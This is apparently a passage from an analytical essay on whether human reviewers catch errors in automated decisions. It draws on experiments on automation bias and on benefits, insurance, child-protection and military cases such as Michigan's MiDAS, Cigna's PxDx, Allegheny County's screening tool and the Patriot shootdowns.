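Reviewers did worst on large errors, where an organisation would most want their help. Sele and Chugunova classed an estimate as a large error if it was at least 26 points off. Reviewers adjusted 60% of these, compared with 64% of the better estimates, and their adjustments to the large errors were smaller. The researchers conclude that the reviewers failed as an "emergency brake".

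That conclusion is a little harsh, because the participants had no way to recognise many of the large errors. If a student with ambitious plans, a prosperous family and a liking for maths does terribly in the test, the model's estimate will be far too high, and a person who sees only the same profile will have no way to tell. The result is best read as a warning about reviewers who have only the information the model has. The participants were also laypeople who never learned how accurate their earlier predictions had been.

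### Earlier experiments and what has changed

The best-known demonstration that experts follow bad advice is a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). According to Sánchez, 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard scale, with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Sánchez warns against applying these figures to routine screening, because the ratings had no consequences and real systems are wrong far less often.

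Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy was 73% unaided and about 11 percentage points lower with advice from a systematically biased model. Explanations of the model's reasoning didn't significantly reduce this loss of accuracy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better.

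In later experiments, physicians did not notice when a machine kept getting worse, training in AI did not protect them from its errors, and reviewers who had already formed a view did not stick to it.

The table compares how often people reached the right answer when the machine was wrong.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Machine answers that were wrong | Right final answer when the machine was wrong |
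|---|---|---|---|
| Schlicker and colleagues, last block | 48 physicians and final-year students | 100% | 58% |
| The trial in Pakistan | 22 physicians with planted errors | 50% | about 62% (estimated) |
| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | 150 laypeople | 33% | 39% |
| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 online workers | 57% | 31% to 82%, depending on the error |
| Dratsch and colleagues, as given by Sánchez | 27 radiologists | 30% | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |

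Averaging these numbers would be a mistake because the researchers chose how hard to make the errors, and the number of possible answers differs from task to task. But no group caught nearly all of the errors, not even the physicians working in their own field.

### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the usual explanation for missed errors, and some of the evidence fits it well. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their workers about AI a week before the task, and those who liked AI missed more errors than the sceptics. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may differ in other ways too.

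However, automation bias can't fully explain these errors. If physicians had simply accepted the machine's answers, they would have scored 90% in the first block of the heart-sound experiment. Most of the mock jurors rejected the wrong rating, yet more than half of those who rejected it still got the verdict wrong. The effect may not be specific to machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert. Sele and Chugunova found that people were equally likely to adjust an algorithm's estimates and a human's, although they made smaller changes to the algorithm's.

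A second explanation is anchoring, as with the judge who sees a defendant's risk score before forming a view. Anchoring can account for a result from the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, in which 66% of people who hadn't yet seen the machine's wrong rating gave the right verdict, compared with 37% of those who had. But if people anchor on whatever comes first, those who had already given the right verdict should have kept it, and many didn't. Something other than anchoring must explain why seeing the machine's answer late does nearly as much harm as seeing it early.

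In the heart-sound experiment, people in the independent-first group lost confidence in their own first answers as the machine deteriorated, even though those answers were as good as before. Their confidence also fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a machine they believed to be 96% accurate began to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

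Deferring to the machine would have been reasonable, given what the researchers had told the physicians. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, believes the machine is right 96% of the time, and assumes that her mistakes and the machine's are unrelated. When they disagree about a yes-or-no question, either she is wrong and the machine is right (0.20 × 0.96 = 0.192), or the reverse is true (0.80 × 0.04 = 0.032). By her estimate, the machine is therefore six times as likely to be right. If its accuracy has in fact fallen to 50%, she is four times as likely to be right when they disagree, but she relies on the 96% figure because she has no way of knowing it is out of date.

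An older experiment by Grgic-Hlaca and colleagues, described by Agudo and colleagues, fits this account. Participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend, then saw a computer's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers had told them that the program was right only 68% of the time, and in most cases participants kept their original answer. The two tasks differ in too many ways to prove that the stated accuracy made the difference, but an organisation that quotes a flattering test result to its reviewers should at least worry that this may make them more likely to accept the program's answers.

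People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did.

Rarity can't explain most of the misses in the experiments above, because the machine was wrong one time in ten in the first block of the heart-sound experiment and at least 30% of the time everywhere else in the table. A handler whose system errs in 2% of refusals has the same difficulties as these participants and the rarity problem as well, so he could catch a smaller share of errors than they did. But he could also catch a larger share, because researchers tend to plant plausible errors, and some real ones are absurd enough for anyone to notice.

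The least psychological explanation is that reviewers often don't know enough to see the error. I find this the most persuasive explanation for the emissions tables, where the share of errors caught fell from 82% to 31% as spotting them required more understanding of the rules.

 

Mammogram readers with more experience also resisted wrong suggestions better, although experience made no difference with the heart sounds.

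Reviewers can also miss what a machine fails to flag. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, readers caught a median of 71% when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. The readers had no wrong suggestion to anchor on in these cases, so the absence of a prompt seems to have been enough to make them look less carefully or doubt what they saw.

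### Where reviewers added value

Reviewers did improve on the machine when it performed badly. In the emissions task, the AI's figures were right for three of the seven scored tables, or 43%, and workers judged 66% to 68% of the figures correctly. In the last block of the heart-sound experiment, the machine got every answer wrong, and participants working with it got 58% right. Most organisations would not knowingly deploy systems this poor, but systems break down, and a reviewer who catches half of the resulting errors prevents a lot of harm before somebody switches the system off.

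The best results come from tasks in which a person can check the machine quickly. Sánchez reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, and cut the reading workload by 44%. It also detected a larger share of all cancers (80.5% against 73.8%) while correctly clearing the same share of healthy women. The radiologists and AI together were therefore better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without it, rather than just flagging more women. Because the trial compared only these two methods, it doesn't show how much the radiologists added to what the AI would have done alone.

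People working with AI did less well on open-ended problems. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez also describes, 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians with GPT-4 met the second of the two standards by doing no worse than unaided physicians, but missed the first by scoring 16 points below the AI alone. This is only indirect evidence about prior review, because they used the AI as a resource and did not formally review its answers.

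Sánchez suggests that ease of checking may explain the contrast. A radiologist can look at the spot the software marked, but a physician checking a diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning, and a physician who could do that reliably would have less need of the software. He presents this as a hypothesis, since no trial has tested it directly. If it is right, a reviewer of benefit refusals should do better with a recommendation that points to the disputed payslip than with a fluent paragraph about why the claimant doesn't qualify.

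Over time, a team could also meet the second standard simply because its reviewers had become worse on their own. In four Polish endoscopy centres, physicians working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covers only three months on either side, and Sánchez notes that changes in the patients or the season could explain the drop.

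### How far these experiments resemble formal approval

In most of these experiments, participants made their own diagnosis or prediction and could consider the machine's answer as advice. The case handler in the benefits office has a narrower task, because the system has already produced a refusal and he must either approve it or intervene. The emissions task and the confirm-or-modify screen are the most similar to his task, and Sele and Chugunova filled in the machine's estimate in advance so that participants could submit it unchanged.

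Unlike many officials, participants also had little time to become bored, since most handled 40 cases or fewer, and they didn't have to justify overrides to a superior. But they lacked outside information like that available to the child-welfare call workers described earlier. The heart-sound participants couldn't examine the patient, and the Swiss students couldn't phone the school. Laboratory catch rates could therefore overstate how many errors staff catch when they approve refusals all day from a summary screen, and understate how many they catch when they talk to claimants.

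Figures from the real RisCanvi system suggest that the first of these errors can be large. Agudo and colleagues cite research showing that officials disagreed with the system in only 3.2% of cases, whereas 83% of participants in the first experiment rejected the rating that contradicted the testimony. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 3.2% covers both right and wrong ratings. Disagreeing was also easier in the experiment, where changing a rating took a couple of clicks. In Catalonia, a second person must validate any change an official makes.

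## What has review done in benefits, insurance and child protection?

The evidence about real reviewers comes from audits, lawsuits, leaked documents and occasional software faults, because nobody plants errors in a working office to test its staff. These records are patchy. A Michigan agency rechecked its fraud findings and counted how many were wrong, but described its staff's part in them only vaguely. There is a figure for overrides in Poland's job centres but none for errors. Journalists reported how fast an American insurer's doctors worked, but the insurer disputes the figure. A software fault in a Pennsylvania child-protection office let researchers compare what staff did when the machine was right with what they did when it was wrong, which was not possible in the other cases.

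### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide who qualified for benefits and which recipients had committed fraud. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the agency accused innocent people and fined them tens of thousands of dollars.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's MiDAS system issued unemployment fraud findings that no staff member had approved. Bridge Michigan describes the system as designed to operate without human oversight. The state unemployment agency reviewed these findings in 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* reports that the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases the system had flagged and concluded that 20,965 of those re-examined (93%) were not fraud. Michigan Public's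 *State review* (2016) gives the same percentage in its headline.

The agency then turned to roughly 28,000 cases that the computer had identified. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes these as cases that "had some level of staff involvement". Their usually quoted error rate is 44%. Government Technology, writing shortly before the results were due, called the rate lower than the computer-only rate but still significant. If 44% is right, staff involvement failed to prevent about 12,000 false accusations.

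The comparison doesn't show that staff cut the error rate by half, because cases weren't assigned at random. Whatever determined which cases staff handled may also have affected how likely the accusation was to be true. For example, if staff handled claimants who had answered the agency's letters and the computer handled those who hadn't, the two sets of accusations would have differed before any official opened a file.

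The figures also leave out the cases in which review worked best. Both percentages are shares of fraud findings, and if an official saw that an accusation was baseless and dropped it, there was no finding to count among the 28,000.

This makes it impossible to work out the catch rate. Suppose that 93% of the accusations that reached staff were false, as in the computer-only cases, and that staff never dropped a true one. For 44% of the findings they approved to be wrong, staff must have caught about 94% of the false accusations, a higher share than any group caught in the experiments. But the result would also be 44% if only 44% of the accusations were false when they reached staff and staff approved everything. The first scenario would require staff to have dropped nearly 200,000 false accusations in under two years, which is hard to believe of an agency that issued about 50,000 findings,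 so the true catch rate was probably well below 94%.

"Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a click on a screen. The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and it counted a fraud finding as wrong if it decided the case was not fraud. A finding against a claimant who was overpaid after an honest mistake would therefore count as wrong, even though she owed some money.

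In August 2015, the agency stopped issuing automatic fraud findings and left them to trained staff. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) announced a federal court settlement that made this change binding. The agency's parent department, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, later said it was refunding more than $20.8 million. MiDAS remained in use, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) complained that it could not change its systems quickly. It said it had chosen a contractor in November 2022 to build a replacement.

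The computer-only findings are good evidence that someone should have reviewed the cases before the agency demanded money, but the findings that involved staff suggest that not just any review would have been enough.

### Poland's job-seeker profiles

In 2014 Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. According to GISWatch, each piece of information about a person earned 0 to 8 points, and the total determined their profile and therefore what help they could apply for. Eight facts, such as age, disability and time out of work, came from registration, and 15 more came from an interview at a computer, according to HIIG, a Berlin research institute. About 2% of people were placed in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III.

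*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, an article on the reform, reports that people given the third profile were formally excluded from most programmes meant to help them back into work, and that nobody could appeal against a profile. A wrong profile would therefore normally stand unless the clerk at the job centre changed it.

In principle, the clerk was well placed to correct a wrong profile. She conducted the interview herself, so she could hear things that the score left out, and she had the authority to change the category. Yet clerks reportedly changed it in fewer than 1% of cases. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, and it isn't obvious what would make a profile right. But if even one in twenty was wrong, clerks corrected at most a fifth of the errors.

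Automation bias may be part of the explanation, but *How context matters* (2025), a study of how welfare staff oversee such systems, argues that earlier research concentrated on the limits of people's thinking and neglected their working conditions. The study examines the policy behind the system, the organisation, the staff's professional role and the technology. All four could have discouraged Polish clerks from overriding the system.

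The policy's aims included cutting costs, according to GISWatch. Moving someone out of the third profile gave them access to programmes that cost money, so offices had a reason to prefer that clerks not do it. Within the organisation, the usual explanations for the low figure are that clerks had little time for each person and feared their supervisors' reactions. Their professional role mattered too, because clerks who think of themselves as counsellors have more reason to question a profile than clerks who process forms.

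Mistakes in the system's results were hard to identify. For example, the interview asked for the main obstacle to returning to work and offered 22 fixed answers, so a man who cared for his mother and also had a bad back could have only one of these recorded. The government had not published how the system worked, and Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that it confused both clerks and the unemployed. A clerk who doesn't know how the points are added up may find a result odd but can't easily show where it went wrong.

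The override rate may also understate how often clerks influenced the result. Clerks recorded the answers, so a clerk who thought someone belonged in the second profile could have chosen answers that put him there, and the office would have recorded no override. An organisation that counts only formal overrides can't tell such cases from those where the clerk accepted the computer's result.

The system ended for other reasons. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog criticised it as discriminatory, opaque and in breach of data protection rights, and that the government decided to scrap it by December 2019.

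### Cigna's bulk denials

American health insurers can refuse to pay for a test or treatment on the grounds that it was not "medically necessary". Many states require a company doctor to review such refusals first. In March 2023, ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Cigna's PxDx software (short for "procedure to diagnosis") compared the code for a test with the code for the patient's condition. If the pair was not on an approved list, the claim went to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims.

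Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took ten seconds to do 50. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000. The directors received monthly scorecards showing how many cases they had cleared. These figures count only denials, so they don't show how often doctors overrode the automated decision.

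Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. In a public reply, it said that it used PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid 94% of these claims automatically, and that doctors could resubmit denied claims with corrected codes. It also said that PxDx only matched codes and involved no algorithms or AI, and Cigna (2025) again denied in court that PxDx was an "algorithm". The denials PxDx produced were automated decisions whether or not it counts as an algorithm.

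Cigna also said that it reviewed claims only after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But the review came before the refusal to pay took effect, so it counts as prior review here. The 94% is the share of claims that the software approved, and we can't tell from it how many of the other 6% deserved to be refused.

Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no alternative in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their positions. The company says the directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information submitted with the claim" before approving a denial.

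Even by Cigna's account, the doctor mostly saw what the software had already compared, so spending longer on the same two codes would not have helped much. One of the patients in ProPublica's article, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had a $350 blood test that showed he lacked vitamin D. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although his own doctor had used the test to find it. An outside reviewer then judged the test necessary, based on information in his medical record that the codes did not contain, and Cigna paid.

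Cigna arranged review this way to save money. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary denial, in which a nurse screens the claim before a doctor reviews it, can cost a few hundred dollars. If a test cost about the same, paying for it was cheaper than reviewing and denying the claim. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal, which is less than a proper review of each claim would have cost. A rule that requires a doctor to read the file may therefore protect patients even if the doctor never catches an error, because it makes small refusals unprofitable.

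Patients can appeal a wrong refusal, but in one document Cigna expected only 5% to do so. If that estimate was right, the medical director's signature was the last check for the other 95%.

Several patients sued, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). At that stage the judge had to treat the patients' allegations as true. The patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and the judge did not accept that this promise was kept "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

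The ruling also narrowed the dispute. The judge found that PxDx had not processed the claims of three of the six patients, and he dismissed the patients' claim for the unpaid benefits themselves. The remaining dispute is mostly about who made the decisions, so Cigna could in principle lose even if every refusal followed its coverage policy. No trial has yet tested the 1.2-second figure. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed in August 2026, both sides asked for a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the brief on whether the case can proceed as a class action.

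### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The claim that 90% of denials were wrong comes from a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, though it often appears beside Cigna's name. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used an AI program called nH Predict to deny care in violation of the patients' insurance terms. The program predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home.

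The plaintiffs allege that about nine in ten appealed denials are reversed. Even if that is true, the figure covers only denials that patients appealed, so it isn't the program's error rate. If an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal ten, and nine of them win, then at least nine denials were wrong, but the other 990 could all have been right or all have been wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all denials is probably lower than 90%, but nobody can tell by how much.

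Cigna's doctors allegedly had too little time and information, whereas naviHealth's staff dealt with individual patients' care but allegedly could not act on what they knew. The Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises an investigation by the health news site STAT, reports that naviHealth set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days its algorithm had projected, and that staff who strayed from the predictions risked dismissal. For a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. Because the target applied overall, a case manager could give one patient an extra week, but would then have to offset it by having somebody else leave early.

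NaviHealth told the STAT reporters Ross and Herman that it used the tool only as a guide to what care a patient might need, not to make coverage determinations. Staff treating advice as a decision is an old problem, and an outsider can't tell from the company's description of the tool whether that happened here. If the reporting is right, the target and the dismissals are better evidence of how staff had to use it.

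The remaining claims against UnitedHealth concern whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In March 2026 the judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records on whether it designed the technology to override doctors' judgement, as Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* reports. In May, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set new deadlines for evidence and for the request to proceed as a class action, so the allegations remain unproven.

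### Laws that require a clinician

Under the California rule quoted by the judge in the Cigna case, only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may refuse a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. The rule does not specify how they must decide. Cigna argued that it complied because its doctors could approve or deny each claim. The judge disagreed, but only on the assumption that the patients had described the process correctly.

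An Arizona law that applies from July 2026, House Bill 2175, requires a medical director to individually review any denial that rests on medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This wording prohibits signing denials in batches. It is less clear whether it would stop a director from glancing at each file and agreeing with the software, since an inspector would have to show that the director hadn't exercised any judgement.

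State rules have limited reach because federal law on employee benefits overrides many state-law claims about employer-provided health plans. It does not override state laws that regulate insurance, and the two sides in the Cigna case argued at length about whether that exception applied.

The federal government also has rules for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* describes limits on how private insurers use prediction tools in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the programme. The government has since brought automated screening into traditional Medicare through its WISeR model, planned to start in January 2026 in six states, including Arizona. Under the model, technology companies use AI to screen requests for certain treatments, such as skin substitutes and implanted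 nerve stimulators. A company may recommend refusal only after a qualified clinician has reviewed the request.

WISeR pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, so a clinician who overrides the software and approves a treatment may reduce her employer's income. Even with the patient's file, enough time and formal authority, she can face much the same pressure as the case managers at naviHealth. Requiring a clinician's review does little to reduce that pressure unless someone outside the company also checks her refusals.

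### Child-protection screening in Allegheny County

The most encouraging of these cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. In August 2016 the county began giving them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each report, which a statistical model calculated from public records on the family. If the model predicted a high enough risk that the child would be removed from home, the report was labeled "mandatory screen-in", but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor agreed.

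*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff took the tool's score into account but did not always follow it. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after the tool's introduction, but the calls they chose matched the score more closely afterwards. They still declined to investigate 34% of the cases marked mandatory. The paper contrasts this with research on bail, where judges vary widely in how far they follow such scores.

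The county then discovered that some live database queries were returning zeros instead of the true values, so the model had calculated some scores from wrong information. Most of these scores were only slightly off. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been and compared how often workers had investigated.

| What the worker saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" label, all cases | 66% |
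| "Mandatory" label, shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15, which should have been higher | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, correct or too high | around 30% |

Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Families that should have had the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whatever score the screen showed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When the mandatory label was a mistake, workers declined to investigate only somewhat more often than usual, in 43% of cases compared with 34% of all mandatory cases. Outside the highest scores, they hardly seemed to notice when a score was too high.

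Several things may explain the difference. A caller's account of an injured or hungry child is a reason to investigate whatever the score, while a reassuring call doesn't prove that a child is safe. Workers also needed a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory case, and a worker has more to fear from wrongly leaving a child in danger than from sending a social worker on an unnecessary visit.

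The corrections were possible because the fault changed the numbers going into the score but not the records that workers could open. If the model treated a family's history with child services as blank, workers could still look it up. They also had information from the call, which the model never used. The staff in Allegheny County therefore had two sources of information they could use to check the score, whereas a Cigna director working from codes had almost none.

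The researchers suggest that experience also helped. The workers had learned to screen calls before there was a score, so they knew how to read the records. The tool also showed them a number with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, for example by listing a family's previous referrals as zero. But the workers might also have accepted it as a good enough summary and not opened the records.

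The "correct" score is only a prediction, and workers could have good reasons to depart from it. The recalculation may also have used some facts that emerged after the call, such as who the suspected abuser was, although the researchers think this had little effect. Social workers' later decisions give the "correct" scores some independent support. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This can't show whether workers declined the right calls, because nobody visited those families.

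The study examined past decisions, so it can't separate the effects of the records, the calls and the workers' experience. The effect of experience may not last, because call workers hired after 2016 have never done the job without a score. The researchers leave open whether these workers would question the score as readily as earlier hires.

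## Can review work when decisions are very fast or very many?

The call workers in Allegheny County could check a score against a family's records because they had time to open them. It is often easy to calculate whether other reviewers have that time. Suppose a benefits office has five reviewers who each spend 6.5 hours a day on reviews, and its software produces 2,000 decisions a day. Together the reviewers have 32.5 hours, or about 58 seconds per decision. That is almost fifty times as long as Cigna's doctors allegedly spent on a denial, but in that time a reviewer has to open the file, read the recommendation, compare it with the employment record, reach a decision and record it.

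If the volume doubles to 4,000 decisions and the office hires nobody, each decision gets 29 seconds. The formal process stays the same, with unchanged instructions and training and a signature on every refusal.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) writes the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items to review, *L* is the time needed to review one properly, and *C* is the reviewers' total time. If a proper check of a benefit refusal takes four minutes, the office needs 8,000 minutes a day to check all 2,000 decisions, but its reviewers have only 1,950. They can properly check about 490 decisions, and the office would need 21 reviewers to check them all.

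Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. With less time, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. The examiners were judging applications rather than a machine's decisions, but it is worrying for a benefits office that they became more inclined to approve applications under pressure.

If the volume keeps growing, hiring only delays the overload. When the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays it by 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, and he intends it for fields such as patents and court filings, where anyone can submit more work. A benefits office is at less risk because its workload depends mainly on how many people lose their jobs, but buying software to search old claims for fraud could suddenly multiply the number of decisions it makes.

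### Why a queue turns review into approval

If the five reviewers spend four minutes on each decision, about 1,500 decisions are left over every day. After 20 working days, roughly 30,000 are waiting, and a new one will wait about three months for review. Even an office with just enough staff for an average day builds up a backlog, because it has no spare time to clear the decisions left over from busy days.

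When reviewers fall behind, the outcome depends on whether decisions can take effect without their approval. If decisions take effect automatically after a few days, most take effect without review. If nothing takes effect until a reviewer signs, managers need to reduce the backlog, and the fastest way is to approve the software's decisions. An override takes longer because the reviewer has to work out the correct result and often has to justify it. A reviewer with 30,000 cases waiting can therefore meet his targets only by agreeing with the software, even if his manager tells him to check carefully.

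The only way to avoid this without adding staff or making fewer decisions is to give somebody the authority to let decisions wait, and to protect that person from the consequences. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, argues that nobody will push the red button if they are penalized for it. This is an opinion rather than a finding, but it fits the reported allegations that naviHealth staff risked dismissal if they strayed from the algorithm's predictions.

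Waiting for review can also do harm. An applicant for a benefit gets no money while her proposed refusal awaits review, so for her the delay resembles a refusal. If the office proposes to stop an existing benefit, it can keep paying until someone has reviewed the case. The office then bears the cost of the delay, and it has the power to hire more reviewers.

### Three military decisions

Armed forces often can't delay a decision, and they can't reverse a mistaken strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft after the system classified each as an enemy missile. On 23 March one battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

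A British board of inquiry examined the first shooting. The Patriot's computer had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew believed it was heading for them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They could check for a reply to an electronic identification signal, but the aircraft sent none, probably because of a fault on board. They could not easily check what other units knew, because the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Their training had focused on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms.

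The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because the aircraft's path was changing. But the crew didn't know that, and waiting could have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on the Patriot's performance in the 2003 Iraq war. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and said the army had trained crews to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in this war allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi missile attacks, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each attack. If the system had raised a false alarm on only one flight in 10,000 and recognised every real attack, it would have produced about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third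 of its alarms would have been false. A crew told only that the system was 99.99% reliable would badly underestimate the risk of hitting a friendly aircraft.

In the best-known recent case, circumstances did much less to limit the time for review. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. According to the report, the army knew from checking a sample that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

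The army denied this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Outsiders can't check the 20-second or 10% figures.

If the officers were right, the check could catch an error only when the system had marked a woman. It would miss a man who shared a militant's name or had been given a militant's old phone. An officer also could not work out in 20 seconds who else was in the building, which affects whether a strike is lawful.

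The targets didn't require this speed, since a suspected militant at home is not an immediate threat to the reviewing officer, as an incoming missile would be. Reviewing each of 37,000 names for five minutes would take about 3,100 hours, so 60 officers could finish in eight working days. Five minutes might still be far too little, but an army that allows only 20 seconds does so by choice. The pressure to hurry comes from the volume of decisions, as it does in the benefits office. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) puts the number of targets that the Israeli military detected with AI between October 2023 and the end of 2025 in the hundreds of thousands, or at least 240 a day. Not every detection leads to a strike, but someone needs to review every strike beforehand.

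Stanislav Petrov had more time than the Patriot crew, but only minutes. On 26 September 1983 he was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

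Petrov had ways to judge the alarm even though he could not see the missile fields himself. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles rather than five. He also knew the satellite system was new and distrusted it. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing, although it would have taken several more minutes to pick up real missiles. He could weigh the first two points almost immediately because he knew them before the alarm went off.

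His case is easy to overstate. Much of the story comes from interviews he gave years later, in which he said he had not been certain. Other people would also have had to decide on any counterattack. One correct override doesn't show how often officers in his position would get it right. Still, the case suggests that how many seconds a reviewer has matters less than what they can compare the output with. The Patriot crew could compare it with one thing, the identification signal, which failed at the same time as the computer. An officer who checks only a target's sex has no information that helps judge whether he is a militant.

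### US policy on human judgement over force

The main American policy, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department issued the directive in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

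The directive doesn't say how much judgement is appropriate. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the phrase has no agreed definition and that American diplomats defended its vagueness in 2016 because the right level depends on the circumstances, including the time available to engage. Allowing less judgement when time is short is sensible for a Patriot crew under missile attack, but it also lets a military lower the standard by buying faster weapons.

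The directive covers weapons that select and engage targets by themselves once a person has activated them, and weapons that engage only targets a person has selected. It does not cover systems that aren't weapons, so it could exclude a program that proposes names to an officer, as Lavender reportedly did, even if the officer approves almost every name.

Pentagon officials describe the policy as stricter than its wording. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official says that under the directive a human operator has always been "in the loop", and that responsibility rests with that operator and the chain of command. But a commander could exercise human judgement over the use of force without reviewing each strike beforehand, by choosing when and where to activate a weapon that then finds its own targets. Just Security interprets the directive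 as not currently authorising offensive weapons of this kind and knows of no reports that the US has deployed any, but notes that the Pentagon has not explicitly ruled it out.

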